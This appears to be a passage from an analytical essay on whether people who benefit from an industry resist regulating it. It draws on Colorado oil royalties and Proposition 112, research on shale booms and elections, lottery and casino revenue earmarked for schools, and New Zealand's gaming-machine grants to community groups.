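Most owners get far less. Colorado's oil and gas was worth about $10.9 billion in 2017. Fitzgerald's figures suggest that private owners held the rights to about 81% of production and collected 15% of that production's value, or roughly $1.3 billion. A royalty owners' association counted 600,000 owners of Colorado minerals, so the average would be about $2,200 a year, twice Alaska's 2026 dividend. But heirs often divide mineral rights over generations, so payments range from a few dollars to very large sums.

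Many people who live beside wells get no royalties. In counties that produced oil or gas, only 11.4% of farm operators owned any mineral rights in 2014, according to Western Livestock Journal's *Mineral rights ownership varies among farm operators across states* (2018). Many landowners have a *split estate*, meaning someone else owns the minerals under their land. In Colorado this is true in 85% of cases, according to Hart Energy's *Fracking bans block untapped wealth*. The mineral owners often live elsewhere. In the average county that Fitzgerald examined, local residents had signed 66% of the leases in Pennsylvania, 35% in Colorado and 15% in North Dakota.

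Tax revenue spreads the benefit more widely. Colorado's producers paid about $497 million in property taxes in 2017 to local governments, school districts and other local bodies. They also pay the state a severance tax, a tax on minerals taken out of the ground. Its annual revenue ranged from $4 million to $265 million within a five-year period.

Exposure is therefore much higher here than for an Alaskan's dividend. In the earlier example, a drastic rule on oil cost each Alaskan about 2% of the dividend through the fund. A landowner with a single well loses the entire royalty if a rule closes it, an exposure of 1, and a driller who is laid off loses the whole salary until finding another job. A school district's exposure depends on how much of its budget comes from wells and on whether the state makes up the difference.

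### Proposition 112

In November 2018 Coloradans voted on Proposition 112, which would have required new oil and gas wells to be at least 2,500 feet from homes, schools and other occupied buildings. This was a vote on a restriction, whereas Alaska's votes were on oil taxes. The existing minimum was 500 feet for a house and 1,000 feet for a school. The proposition would also have protected "vulnerable areas" such as playgrounds, rivers and irrigation canals, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado Proposition 112*.

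Making the required distance from a house five times as long makes the protected area 25 times as large, about 450 acres instead of 18. In *Colorado Ballot Initiative #97* (2018), the state regulator, the Colorado Oil & Gas Conservation Commission, calculated that the measure would close 85% of Colorado's non-federal land to new wells, and 94% in the five counties that produced the most. The measure did not apply to federal land, which makes up about 36% of the state.

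Opponents said this was close to a ban. But the regulator had measured only the surface. Companies can drill down and then sideways for up to a mile, twice the length of the setback, so they could have reached some of the oil under the closed land from outside it. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, made this argument in support of the measure.

The rule also exempted existing wells, so it would not have cut royalties at first. Losses would have come later, because a modern well produces most in its first year and less each year after. A well that pays its owner $10,000 in the first year and 30% less each year afterwards pays $2,401 in the fifth. If new wells would otherwise have kept the owner's income at $10,000, the owner's exposure to the rule rises from 0 in the first year to 0.76 in the fifth. Owners still waiting for their first well could have lost all the royalties they hoped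 for. Drilling crews would have been affected soonest, since they depend on new wells.

The campaign against the measure warned about losing jobs, tax revenue and royalties. One group predicted the loss of more than 140,000 jobs and up to $1 billion in tax revenue by 2030. Neil Ray, who led the royalty owners' association, said that a single field in Weld County could yield over $25 billion in royalties. Ray also helped lead a group funded by the industry, which is a reason to treat his figure with caution. He also warned about money for schools and roads, which gave people without mineral rights a reason to vote no.

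Committees opposing the measure raised $31.9 million and its supporters raised $1.7 million, although some of the opposing committees were also campaigning on other measures. The main industry committee helped fund the campaign for Amendment 74, which would have required compensation for owners when a law reduced the value of their property. In principle, a mineral owner could then have accepted the setback and been compensated for the loss. Voters rejected the amendment too.

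Proposition 112 lost 55.1% to 44.9%. In a mid-October poll of 800 registered voters, 52% had supported it, including 73% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans. The industry's advertising may have changed minds in the last three weeks, as Chong and colleagues' experiment on self-interest would suggest. The poll also made respondents choose yes or no, and some of them may not have voted. Party leaders gave mixed signals, with the Colorado Democratic Party supporting the measure and its candidate for governor, Jared Polis, opposing it.

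In *Coloradans reject restrictions on drilling distances from homes and schools*, published in The Conversation, sociologists who had studied drilling communities for seven years blamed the defeat on the industry's economic power and political clout. The Denver Post attributed it to more effective messaging than the environmentalists' by an industry with "a large worker base", an explanation closer to the argument about benefits.

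### Where the opposition lived

The county results on Proposition 112 look like strong evidence that benefits affect support for regulation. In Weld County, the centre of Colorado's drilling, 75% voted against the measure. Support exceeded 70% in Boulder, Pitkin and San Miguel counties, all Democratic strongholds, according to OK Energy Today's *Colorado's oil and gas counties helped defeat Proposition 112* (2018).

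Raimi, Krupnick and Bazilian (2020), in *Partisanship and Proximity Predict Opposition to Fracking in Colorado*, matched well locations with precinct voting results. They published the counts in an article for the magazine Resources. Of the 261 precincts with wells, 234 (90%) voted against the measure, but so did 62% of the precincts without wells. Of all the precincts that rejected the measure, 86% had no wells. Precincts differ in size, so these percentages are not shares of the vote, but many of the measure's opponents lived in precincts without wells.

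Royalties alone could explain the measure's defeat only if they had turned more than a third of the royalty owners living in Colorado against it, even if all of them voted. That would be a very large effect. The measure lost by 254,546 votes, so about 127,000 people would have had to switch sides for it to pass. If 61% of the 600,000 owners lived in Colorado, as Fitzgerald's lease records suggest, there were about 366,000 of them in the state. The 600,000 figure comes from the owners' own association.

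Raimi and colleagues estimated that support for the measure fell by 0.74% (apparently percentage points) for each extra well per square mile. A precinct with ten wells per square mile would have given the measure about 7 points less support than one with none. This doesn't show that the wells caused the opposition, because drilling mostly takes place in rural areas that also vote Republican.

Among precincts with similar Republican votes for governor, the figure fell to 0.2%, or 2 points for ten wells. That estimate may still be too high, because precincts that vote alike can differ in other ways, or too low, if drilling itself made people more Republican.

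Even if 0.2% is right, precinct totals can't show which voters account for it. Suppose 5% of the voters in a precinct with ten wells per square mile own royalties. If royalties caused the whole 2-point gap, 40% of those owners must have switched sides. But the gap could also come from oil workers, from parents worried about school budgets, or from people who have lived beside wells for decades without trouble.

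The last result is that support for the measure was 0.2% higher for each extra well per square mile drilled between 2000 and 2018. This is the hardest result to reconcile with the argument about benefits, because a new well pays more than an old one and needs a crew to drill it, so recent drilling should have increased opposition. Raimi and colleagues point to the growing suburbs near Denver, where newcomers had moved for the scenery and then experienced a drilling boom. Few of them are likely to have owned the minerals under their houses, which means that much of the money went to other people while they lived with the trucks and noise.

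### Shale booms as a natural experiment

Researchers have looked for a cleaner comparison in the spread of *fracking*, which releases oil or gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals underground to crack rock. After 2003, fracking suddenly made it profitable to drill in shale rock. Geology determined which places had shale, so the windfall was largely unrelated to residents' politics.

Fedaseyeu and colleagues studied elections in seven states from 1996 to 2012. They compared changes in areas that had booms with changes in areas that did not, which accounts for any lasting political differences between them. After a boom, the Republican share of the vote for the House of Representatives rose by 3.2 percentage points. The statistical evidence for that figure is fairly weak, but the evidence is stronger for Senate, governor and presidential elections. Booming areas had not been moving towards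 the Republicans beforehand.

The effect came from seats that Democrats held, where the Republican vote rose by 4.5 points and a Democrat's risk of losing the seat rose by 23 points. Members from booming districts then scored about 11 points lower than before on a 100-point scorecard of environmental votes in Congress. Scores for the same members over time fell by only about 2 points, too small a drop to distinguish from zero, so the change came from voters replacing their representatives rather than persuading them to vote differently.

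Why voters did so is less clear. Fedaseyeu gave two reasons in *How Fracking Caused the US to Steer to the Right* (Todesco). People who gain from fracking don't want environmental rules that could prevent it, and people who become richer want lower taxes. The second reason doesn't depend on where the money comes from. A lottery win could have the same effect, and the paper cites research suggesting that it does. Scores on civil liberties fell by 15 points, more than scores on the environment, so the results can't be read as a measure of opposition to drilling rules.

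Cooper, Kim and Urpelainen (2018), in *The Broad Impact of a Narrow Conflict*, objected that companies drill where politicians let them, so Republican success might lead to drilling as well as result from it. They therefore looked at where the gas lay instead of where companies had drilled. They studied 55 congressional districts along the edge of the Marcellus Shale, a vast gas deposit in the north-eastern United States, and compared 2003–04 with 2010–11.

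Members from the shale districts took the pro-environment side in 43% of votes before the boom and 33% afterwards. Among members from neighbouring districts without shale, the share rose from 38% to 43%. The shale districts therefore moved 15 points away from the environmental side relative to their neighbours. Other versions of the calculation give an effect of up to 20 points.

Here too, most of the drop in pro-environment votes came from elections. Shale districts became 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to have a Republican representative, relative to their neighbours. Where the same party kept the seat, the drop was at most about 8 points, and in some versions of the analysis it was not statistically reliable.

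Republicans' large gains across the country in the 2010 election may explain some of the difference between the shale districts and their neighbours. The second period included that election, and comparing neighbours removes a national swing only if it affects both groups equally. Before the boom, Republicans held about 60% of the shale seats and 74% of the others, so the shale districts had proportionally more Democrats left to defeat.

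Both studies also depend on the limited choice of candidates in American elections, which makes voters' opinions hard to infer. A voter who wants looser rules on drilling but strict protection for wildlife usually has no candidate who supports both. Cooper and colleagues found signs of a decline even in votes on oceans, transport and wildlife, although the estimate was smaller and uncertain. A modest change in voters' views on gas can thus lead to a large change in environmental law. Proposition 112 avoided this problem because people could vote against the setback and still vote for a Democrat, as many did in electing Polis.

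### Changed opinions or a changed electorate?

Republicans can gain vote share after a boom even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose a district has 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, and 60% of each group votes. Each party gets 300 votes. If turnout among Democrats falls to 56%, they get 280 votes and the Republican share rises from 50% to 51.7%. This 1.7-point increase is more than half of the 3.2-point shift that Fedaseyeu and colleagues found.

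In *Voters and Donors*, Sances and You (2022) linked individual records of voting and political donations to the number of fracking wells in each zip code. They compared people in fracking areas with people elsewhere, before and after the boom began in 2005. In the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections, turnout in fracking areas was an estimated one to two percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. Among the most liberal voters, it was as much as ten points lower, according to their JOP Blog post, *How Fracking Increased Inequality in Political Participation*. In the states with the most fracking, turnout among the most conservative voters rose slightly.

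In those same states, donations to Republican candidates rose by about 20% and donations to Democrats fell by a similar amount. Sances and You think donors, who tend to be wealthy, got more of the gains from fracking and fewer of the nuisances.

The fall in turnout is surprising because larger dividends raised turnout in Alaska. The effects may differ because a drilling boom, unlike a dividend, brings money to only some people and changes the place where everyone lives. Sances and You suggest that people in fracking areas got less education, perhaps because jobs drew them out of school, and that elections became less competitive, both of which tend to reduce voting.

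These results don't rule out a change in opinions. A liberal who doesn't vote may have come to like the gas industry without being willing to vote Republican, and Sances and You mention such mixed feelings as a possible reason for not voting. But given these results, a Republican gain can't be taken as proof that recipients turned against regulation. Supporters of a drilling rule need to win people over if opinions have changed, but they may do better to get people who already agree with them to vote if the electorate has changed.

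### Royalty owners and their neighbours

Election results can't isolate the effect of royalties, because a boom brings jobs, taxes, trucks and newcomers at the same time. Split estates, where different people own the land and the minerals under it, come closer to doing so. Two neighbours may both live with gas wells on their land, but only the one who also owns the gas collects royalties. The other owns only the surface, because a previous owner sold the minerals long ago.

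Collins and Nkansah (2013), in *Divided Rights, Expanded Conflict*, surveyed West Virginian landowners with drilling on their land. Of those who owned no mineral rights, 60% were dissatisfied with the drilling, compared with 21% of those who owned at least some. When asked what benefits they saw from drilling, 45% of those without mineral rights and 2% of those with them answered "none".

The 39-point gap comes from a small sample, with 75 landowners in one group and 48 in the other. When Collins and Nkansah adjusted for other differences, the gap shrank to about 13 points and was no longer statistically significant. That adjustment may go too far, because it included whether landowners complained of inadequate compensation and whether they had received free gas or better roads. If payment makes people content, comparing only people who are equally happy with their payment hides its effect.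 In the version they later published, Collins and Nkansah found that dissatisfaction depended mainly on the number of problems landowners reported and on benefits other than money.

Besides receiving royalties, people who own the minerals can usually negotiate a lease, while those who own only the surface often can't refuse the drilling. One surface owner wrote, "As a surface owner we really have no rights". Some of these owners' anger may be about having no say, in which case paying them would only partly reduce it.

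The survey also measured satisfaction, not support for regulation. A landowner who is happy with a well may still want stricter safety rules, and one who is unhappy with it may only want more money. The mineral owners surveyed complained most often that their lease paid too little. Fitzgerald describes frequent disputes between royalty owners and companies, which often deduct 10% or more from royalties for costs such as transport. Royalty owners can therefore criticize a company fiercely over their payments and still join it in opposing a setback rule.

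Royalty owners' groups report a better relationship with the industry. In a survey of members of three websites for royalty owners, 71% were satisfied or neutral about operations on their land, and more than 90% would lease it again, according to the Washington Examiner's *Royalty owners see fracking up close and like what they see*. The websites have an interest in that result, and the survey had no comparison group. Counting neutral answers with satisfied ones also makes the industry look better. The 71% figure is still plausible, because 79% of the mineral owners in West Virginia were satisfied or neutral.

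People may oppose regulation that would deny them royalties they have not yet received. When New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, banned fracking in 2014, several towns near the border with Pennsylvania threatened to secede and join it, Fedaseyeu and colleagues report. These towns sat on the same shale as Pennsylvanian towns that had grown rich. But the prospect of money does not always prevent opposition to fracking. Cooper and colleagues cite a count of 487 American municipalities that had passed measures against fracking by August 2015, though the count comes from a group that campaigns against it.

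### Supporting an industry and the rules on it

People can support both drilling and regulation. Krupnick and Siikamäki surveyed 1,716 adults in Pennsylvania and Texas, of whom 59% supported shale gas development and 20% opposed it. On average, respondents were willing to pay for programmes to reduce its risks. For example, households would pay about $25 to $30 a year in higher energy bills to prevent problems with 1,000 drinking-water wells. The amounts were generally similar in the two states, although the researchers had expected Texans to pay less because their economy depends more on oil and gas.

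The survey did not separate people who received royalties or oil wages from everyone else. It also described programmes that would raise energy bills rather than close wells, so even a royalty owner might have expected to lose little. The results show that people can like an industry without rejecting rules on it, but not what recipients would do if a rule threatened their income.

Evidence from Norway is better on that point, at least for wages. *Fossil fuels, employment, and support for climate policies* (Tvinnereim and Ivarsflaten, 2016) used the Norwegian Citizen Panel, a regular online survey, to compare oil and gas workers with other Norwegians. The workers were less likely to support climate policies that would be especially costly to their industry, but they supported other climate policies as much as everyone else did.

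This is what the idea of exposure predicts. It also makes it less likely that the industry simply attracted people who disliked climate policy, because such workers should have opposed all of it. But workers might still have taken their jobs because they already liked oil, or have learned from colleagues to defend it. Ivarsflaten mentions such networks as a possible influence in the University of Bergen's *Climate policy*.

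Political parties may respond less than workers do. Egli, Knecht and colleagues found in *The politics of phasing out fossil fuels* that Norway's parties kept the same positions on the petroleum industry after oil prices crashed in 2014 and the industry shed jobs. Most politicians in the American shale districts also kept their positions, but voters replaced many of them.

Ivarsflaten recommends combining climate policies with new jobs, in related areas such as geothermal energy or in new fields such as zero-emission shipping. Workers would then have less to lose from the policies because they would have other work to go to. The jobs would not help a landowner whose gas stays underground, or a school district that depends on taxing that gas.

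## Gambling revenue earmarked for schools

Schools that receive lottery and casino money may depend on gambling much less than the name "education lottery" suggests, because state legislators also decide how much ordinary tax revenue those schools get. Legislators can cut that funding when gambling money arrives and restore it when gambling money falls. A school district that taxes gas wells, by contrast, loses money when drilling stops.

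By 2007, 42 American states ran lotteries, and most earmarked the profits, usually for some part of education, as Clotfelter and Cook reported in *Ends and Means in State Lotteries* (2007). Of every dollar players spent, the average lottery paid about 60 cents in prizes and 11 cents in running costs, including commissions to shops, and the state kept a little under 30 cents.

### Where an earmarked dollar goes

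Earmarked money is usually *fungible*, meaning a dollar from one source can replace a dollar from another. Suppose a state spends $1 billion a year of general tax revenue on schools, then starts a lottery that earns $100 million a year for them. If legislators leave the $1 billion alone, schools get $1.1 billion. If legislators cut it to $920 million, schools get $1.02 billion, only $20 million more than before the lottery, and $80 million becomes available for roads, prisons or tax cuts. In both cases, every lottery dollar goes to schools, as the law requires.

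In 1985, the governor of Illinois signed a law earmarking all lottery proceeds, about $520 million, for education. But that year's education budget stayed at $2.64 billion, according to Sirkin's *Lotteries* (1985). New York reduced its general funding for schools by the amount its lottery raised.

Fungibility also reduces exposure. If the state in the example closed its lottery and legislators put back the $80 million, schools would lose $20 million, a fifth of their lottery money, so their exposure to the closure would be 0.2. Michigan's deputy school superintendent, Douglas Roberts, estimated in 1985 that without the state's lottery, legislators would replace all but 10% or 15% of the $400 million it gave schools. That implies an exposure of 0.10 to 0.15, and a loss of $40 million to $60 million from a state school budget of $2.2 billion. A Michigan teacher who knew this had little financial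 reason to defend the lottery, while one who assumed legislators would replace none of the money would have thought $400 million was at stake.

Economists disagree about whether earmarking affects school budgets. In Pantuosco, Seyfried and Stonebraker's model (*The Impact of Lotteries on State Education Expenditures*, 2007), a lottery gives legislators the same extra money whether or not it is earmarked, and they divide it in the way that wins them the most support. An earmark matters only if it changes how voters react. Legislators have a reason to add money if voters check that schools got more, but they can spend less on schools without losing support if voters assume that the lottery has taken care of them.

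Novarro (2002), in *Does Earmarking Matter?*, found that a dollar of lottery profit earmarked for education raised education spending by about 36 cents more than a dollar with no earmark, and by 60 cents more than a dollar earmarked for something else. At that rate, $100 million of profit earmarked for education would bring schools about $36 million more than the same profit with no earmark. Their total gain from the lottery would be larger if profit with no earmark also raised school spending.

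Pantuosco and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result. Using data from 1984 to 2001, they studied 12 states, comparing those that earmarked lottery profits for schools with neighbours that put the profits into the general budget. Lottery revenue rarely raised school spending in the states with earmarks, but it usually did in the states without them. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed also found little or no gain from earmarking. The sample was small, though, and the states with earmarks tended to spend less per pupil. Some may have adopted an earmark because their schools were already short of money.

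Earmarks can also shift money from some students to others. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* found that, over 20 years, states that earmarked lottery revenue for higher education raised college funding by about 5%. These states gave more scholarships for good grades but cut aid for poorer students by about 12%. The policy, which supporters presented as help for education, may have left students who relied on that aid worse off.

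Georgia avoided much of the problem. When its lottery began in 1993, the state used the profits for four new programmes, which had no existing budgets to cut. McCrary and Condrey's *The Georgia Lottery* finds that education spending clearly rose as a result. The best known of the programmes, the HOPE scholarship, covers tuition, fees and books at Georgia colleges for students with at least a B average. Since only the lottery paid for HOPE, its recipients had much more to lose from a lottery ban than Michigan's schools did.

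### Winning votes for gambling

Clotfelter and Cook divide voters into people who want to play the lottery, people who oppose gambling whatever it pays for, and "pragmatists" who would accept a lottery only for its revenue. Promising the money to schools is a way to win over the pragmatists.

*Who Plays the Georgia Lottery?* (McCrary and Pavlak, 2002) reports a telephone survey of 803 Georgia heads of household, conducted in 2000. About 78% said they would vote to continue the lottery. When McCrary and Pavlak combined this question with one about using the money for other purposes, 46% were pragmatists who supported the lottery only if it funded education, while 29% supported it regardless and 25% opposed it.

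The 46% may overstate how much the earmark matters. Interviewers had first asked several questions about pre-kindergarten classes and HOPE, so people were already thinking about education. They also did not say whether HOPE would continue if the lottery money went elsewhere. Someone who answered no may have been defending the scholarship without having any firm view on gambling.

Experiments that change only the stated use of the money are a better test, and two of them produced different results. The University of North Florida asked 685 likely voters about legalising sports betting, apparently in 2022. Support was 50% in the half who heard nothing about revenue and 60% in the half who heard that the tax revenue would go to education, according to The Capitolist's *Poll*. With about 340 people in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than seven points.

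Turner and Lasley (2022), in *Sports Betting in the Commonwealth*, found no gain like Florida's when they surveyed 690 Kentuckians using four versions of a question about sports betting. Support was 71% when the revenue had no stated purpose, 73% when it would lower taxes, and 67% both when it would go to schools and when it would go to college scholarships. If a quarter of the sample answered each version, these differences could be due to chance, but a ten-point gain like Florida's still looks unlikely.

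Question wording may explain part of the difference. All four Kentucky versions mentioned revenue, so they tested whether people preferred schools to other uses. The Florida experiment compared school funding with no mention of money, so some of its ten-point effect may have come from the promise of revenue for any useful purpose. But Kentuckians were no more supportive when the question mentioned revenue than when it didn't, and many already favoured sports betting, which left fewer people to persuade.

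Actual votes are harder to interpret. In 2002 Tennesseans voted on a lottery whose supporters cited HOPE as the model. Stitt, Giacopassi and Nichols (2006), in *Voting for a Lottery*, compared the results across counties and found that support was lower where people had more education, but was not correlated with income. Spending on lottery tickets followed the same pattern, so they concluded that the vote reflected a desire to play.

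The prospect of a scholarship does not explain that pattern well. In Georgia, better-educated households were generally more likely to have a HOPE recipient, so self-interest should have made Tennessee's better-educated counties more supportive of the lottery. But the promise of money for education was the same in every county, so it could have added votes everywhere without affecting the differences between counties, which were all that Stitt and colleagues could measure.

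In October 1999, Alabama's voters rejected a lottery modelled on Georgia's, although polls a month earlier had put support at about 60%. The lottery would have raised at least $150 million a year for college scholarships, pre-kindergarten and school technology, according to *Alabamians Vote Down Lottery Plan* (Robelen, 1999). It lost by 54.2% to 45.8%, according to Ballotpedia's *Alabama State Lottery, Amendment 1 (October 1999)*.

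Observers largely credited churches and conservative groups with the lottery's defeat. Christianity Today reported that one Baptist church in Mobile gave the campaign against it $25,000 that the church had set aside for a new van. According to Education Week (1999), another group asked teenagers to pledge that they would refuse scholarships paid for by the lottery. Opponents also insisted that voting against the lottery was not voting against education, which gave people who cared about schools a way to vote no.

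The plan for the money had not changed between the polls and the vote, so the earmark evidently was not enough to keep the lottery's early support against a well-organised moral campaign. The earmark may still have reduced the margin of defeat. Results also differed between states in November 2008, when Maryland voters approved slot machines to help fund education and Maine voters rejected a casino that would have given education 11% of its gambling income (Education Week, 2008).

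### Do HOPE families defend the lottery?

All these experiments and votes were about whether to allow more gambling. A voter who supports legalising betting to help schools may still want strict limits on it. Researchers need to study people who already receive the money to find out whether it makes them resist such limits.

The HOPE scholarship is well suited to studying how benefits shape support for regulation because recipients know they received it, and many know what it was worth to them. In McCrary and Pavlak's survey, 23% of households had a member who had received it, and about a quarter of recipients would not have gone to college or technical school otherwise. Students qualify through their grades, so self-selection by people who already favor the industry is less of a problem than it is with oil leases or shares.

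Self-interest alone would lead a family that receives a HOPE scholarship and doesn't gamble to oppose almost any limit on the lottery. If a limit on advertising reduced lottery profits by 5% and the state cut every scholarship by the same percentage, a student with a $4,000 scholarship would lose $200. The family would gain little from a rule that protected other people from gambling. The people who most need that protection often don't receive the scholarships. Georgians with less education were more likely to play heavily but less likely to have a HOPE recipient at home.

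McCrary and Pavlak found that households that had received HOPE or lottery-funded pre-kindergarten were no more supportive of the lottery than households that had not, after allowing for race, sex, age, income, education and how often people played. Frequent players, people with college degrees and people under 26 were more supportive.

This is the most direct evidence on recipients, and it counts against the idea that benefits make people loyal to an industry. Voting to continue a lottery means opposing its abolition, the most severe restriction possible. Abolition would also have removed HOPE's only source of money, so if self-interest strongly shaped people's views, its effect should have appeared here.

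But the test could have missed a modest effect. The sample included only about 185 HOPE households, so chance could easily hide a difference of less than seven points. Controlling for age may also have removed part of the effect. A 25-year-old in 2000 was 18 when the lottery began, so people under 26 were the most likely to have used HOPE themselves. Some families without a recipient also had a stake in HOPE, because their children might qualify later.

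Many Georgians who supported the lottery only if it funded education had received nothing from HOPE or lottery-funded pre-kindergarten. At most 33% of households had benefited from either programme, yet 46% of respondents made their support conditional on education funding. Even if that 46% included every respondent whose household had benefited, at least 13% of respondents set the condition without having benefited. Some were probably thinking of their children's future, but the result also fits sociotropic concern.

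The signs that Georgians defended the scholarship itself are clearer. In 1998 the state amended its constitution to make HOPE and pre-kindergarten the first priorities for lottery money. McCrary and Pavlak thought HOPE was too popular for politicians to change drastically, although they recommended limiting it for richer families. McCrary and Condrey thought demand might outgrow lottery revenue and the state might have to add general tax money. Families could then protect HOPE by demanding more money from the general budget, without taking a position on gambling.

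The survey did not ask about smaller limits, such as less advertising or fewer draws, which would cost HOPE families less than abolition.

### School money in exchange for a looser rule

In 2008, Missouri was the only state that limited gamblers' losses. It barred them from buying more than $500 worth of casino chips in any two-hour period. That year, the state's voters decided on Proposition A, which would remove the limit and put the resulting tax revenue into a new fund for schools.

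The measure also banned future loss limits, raised the casino tax from 20% to 21% and capped the number of casinos, according to the Missouri Secretary of State's *2008 Ballot Measures*. The state auditor expected schools to receive more than $100 million a year. Existing casinos and business groups supported the measure, according to the Associated Press article *Groups oppose Mo. casino ballot measure*.

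Organisations representing schools were much less enthusiastic. The Missouri School Boards Association stayed neutral, and its spokesman, Brent Ghan, said many members were wary of the plan. The campaign's advertisements featured individual teachers, but according to an opponent quoted in the St. Louis Beacon's *Is Prop A about gambling or education -- or both?* (2008), none of the state's teachers' unions backed the measure. Five local superintendents objected to its official name, the "Schools First" initiative. One of them, Ron Anderson, told the Southeast Missourian that it was "all about gaming" (*Southeast Missouri superintendents weigh in on Proposition A*).

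Experience with fungible money had made school leaders cautious, and they had little reason to fight for $100 million if they doubted they would keep it. Ghan said that voters who had approved gambling to fund schools tended to wonder where the money had gone when their local district asked for a tax increase. Gambling revenue could therefore cost schools some of their other funding even if legislators cut nothing.

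Ballotpedia's *Missouri 2008 ballot measures* records that voters approved the measure by 56% to 44%. A majority was therefore willing to give up a safeguard, the $500 loss limit, in a package that included money for schools, but the result does not show that the money persuaded them. Some voters may have wanted the higher casino tax or the cap on new casinos, and others may have thought the limit useless. The head of the state's gambling regulator pointed out that a gambler who had lost $500 could go to another casino and lose $500 more. The average visitor lost only about $69, so the limit probably seemed irrelevant to most people.

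Under Missouri's school funding formula, some districts did not stand to gain from the measure. *Some schools not expected to benefit from casino measure* (Lieb) reports that about a quarter of pupils lived in districts that would get nothing in its first year. Hazelwood and Rockwood, near St. Louis, could each expect nearly $1.7 million a year, while the city's own schools could expect nothing. Researchers could compare the vote in the two groups of districts, after allowing for party and income. A higher yes vote in the districts that stood to gain would suggest that school money weakened support for the limit.

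### The fight over sports betting

Sports betting has revived the argument about revenue. It is now legal in 39 states, according to the Manhattan Institute's *A Bad Bet*, and the industry's case for legalisation relied heavily on the taxes it would pay. Missouri voters approved sports betting in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri Amendment 2, Sports Betting Initiative (2024)*. Barshad reported that the plan directed tax revenue to education and that the state's professional sports teams backed it.

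In November 2026 Nebraskans rejected two proposals to expand betting, according to Law360's *Sports And Betting On The Ballot*. In Texas, by contrast, the midterm elections improved the chances of gambling bills in the next legislative session, according to Koski's *Texas lawmakers to discuss gambling legislation this upcoming session* (2026). Like the lottery referendums, these disputes are about whether to allow gambling.

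In September 2026, Virginia lawmakers were discussing limits to prevent betting on phones from becoming an addiction. News From The States' *As sports betting surges, Virginia weighs how to curb gambling harms* (2026) named betting companies, public health experts and lawmakers as the parties involved, rather than parents or teachers defending school budgets. In college sport, Charlie Baker, the president of the National Collegiate Athletic Association, hopes to "dramatically limit" bets on events within a game, such as one player's score, according to CBS News' *NCAA president says he hopes to "dramatically limit" prop betting* (2026).

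Lawmakers may have the strongest financial reason to resist such limits. If they have used gambling revenue to free up money for roads or tax cuts, they will have to find that money elsewhere when betting falls. Pantuosco and colleagues note that even legislators who dislike lotteries can feel unable to give them up, partly because residents would buy tickets in neighbouring states. Clotfelter and Cook found that state lotteries had faced little challenge once they were running. Dependence on the revenue could explain this, but so could the lotteries' popularity with players.

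Americans have become more critical of legal sports betting despite the tax revenue it raises. In the summer of 2025, 43% told Pew Research Center that its legality in much of the country was bad for society, up from 34% in 2022, according to Slashdot's *Americans Increasingly See Legal Sports Betting as a Bad Thing For Society*. If earmarking protects the industry, opinion should have worsened less in states that give the tax revenue to schools than in states that put it into the general budget, but national figures cannot show whether it did.

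## Organisations that depend on an industry's money

If an industry's money affects anyone's position on regulation, the effect should be easier to find among organisations than among voters. A sports association that pays its coaches from gambling grants may employ someone whose job includes reading bills about lottery advertising, while a family with a HOPE scholarship is unlikely to read one.

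One reason is that each organisation has more at stake than an individual resident would. If a rule cut an industry's giving by $1 million a year, 500,000 residents sharing that money would lose $2 each, and few of them would write to a legislator about it. If the money went to 20 charities instead, each would lose $50,000, perhaps one employee's pay. The charities also know who provides the money, because they had to apply for it.

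A company can also stop giving grants whenever it likes. If a charity receives a $100,000 grant and a safety rule would reduce the company's giving by 1%, the rule would cost the charity $1,000. But if the charity thinks it has a 20% chance of losing the whole grant for supporting the rule in public, the expected cost of speaking up is $20,000. The charity may therefore keep quiet even if it wants the rule to pass. Alaskans don't face this problem, because the state pays the dividend to critics of the oil industry too.

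### New Zealand's gaming-machine grants

Non-profit trusts and societies run most of the gaming machines, or "pokies", in New Zealand's pubs and clubs. By law, they must give at least 40% of the proceeds, after sales tax, to community causes. In 2019 players lost NZ$939 million on machines outside casinos, and about 13,000 organisations received $241 million in grants, an average of about $18,600 each, according to PGF Group, Hāpai Te Hauora and the Salvation Army's *Ending community sector dependence on pokie funding* (2020). Half the grant money went to sport, including $1.52 million to the Auckland Rugby Union.

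Only 1.3% of New Zealanders regularly play pub machines. Estimates of problem gamblers' share of the losses range from 30% to 60%, or $282 million to $563 million in 2019, which is more than all the grants combined. Marriott (2025), in *Preferred Regulatory Settings*, cites research showing that deprived communities supply 74% of the machines' proceeds and receive 12% of the grants.

Local councils decide whether pubs may add gambling machines or move them to new premises. PGF Group, Hāpai Te Hauora and the Salvation Army report in a white paper that grant recipients support the machine operators when councils review these policies. That would be a clear case of recipients helping an industry to resist restrictions, but the paper doesn't count the recipients who did so or describe what they argued. The three organisations want government grants to replace the machine money, and write that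 many community groups would rather not take it but have no alternative.

A dispute over online casinos is much better documented. In mid-2025 the government introduced a bill to license up to 15 of them. New Zealanders were already gambling on thousands of overseas websites, with no local protection. The bill would ban unlicensed casinos and impose rules to reduce harm, but it would also let licensed casinos advertise, which the law had forbidden. Operators would pay a 12% duty and a 1.24% levy for problem gambling services. They would not have to give money to community groups, as operators of pub machines do.

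Nearly fifty national and regional sports bodies jointly opposed this omission. In their *Guidance pack for Online Casino Gambling Bill public submission process* (2025), the organisers called legalising online casinos "a good thing", but feared that players would move from pub machines to their phones and that the grants would disappear. They gave clubs a template letter, told them it would take 30 to 40 minutes to complete, and warned that politicians would not take the problem seriously unless clubs complained.

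In September 2025 the sports bodies still opposed the bill as it stood. Martin Snedden, a former head of New Zealand Cricket, said it was "intended to do the right thing" but had "one glaring omission", according to Waiwiri-Smith's *Sporting bodies unite to oppose online gambling bill* (2025). Sport Otago's chief executive, James Nation, praised the attempt to regulate offshore gambling but called it "morally wrong" to let in overseas companies with no duty to give anything back, the Otago Daily Times reported in *South lobbies for gambling Bill changes*. Creative New Zealand (2025), the national arts council, which gets 75% of its public funding from lottery profits, also supported the bill's aims but worried about its own income.

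The sports bodies mainly wanted a share of the revenue, while the Children's Commissioner objected to the gambling itself. In Mana Mokopuna's *Submission on the Online Casino Gambling Bill* (2025), the commissioner opposed the whole bill, criticised the government for regulating online casinos instead of banning them, and warned that advertising would make gambling seem normal to children.

Of the 4,837 submissions to the parliamentary committee on the online casino gambling bill, 3,966 (82%) called for money for the community, according to Buddle Findlay's *Select committee reports back on online casino gambling bill*. The organisers had handed out a template, so this figure measures their ability to mobilise clubs better than it measures public opinion. Still, they did mobilise the clubs, whereas many groups of beneficiaries in Campbell's review never organised.

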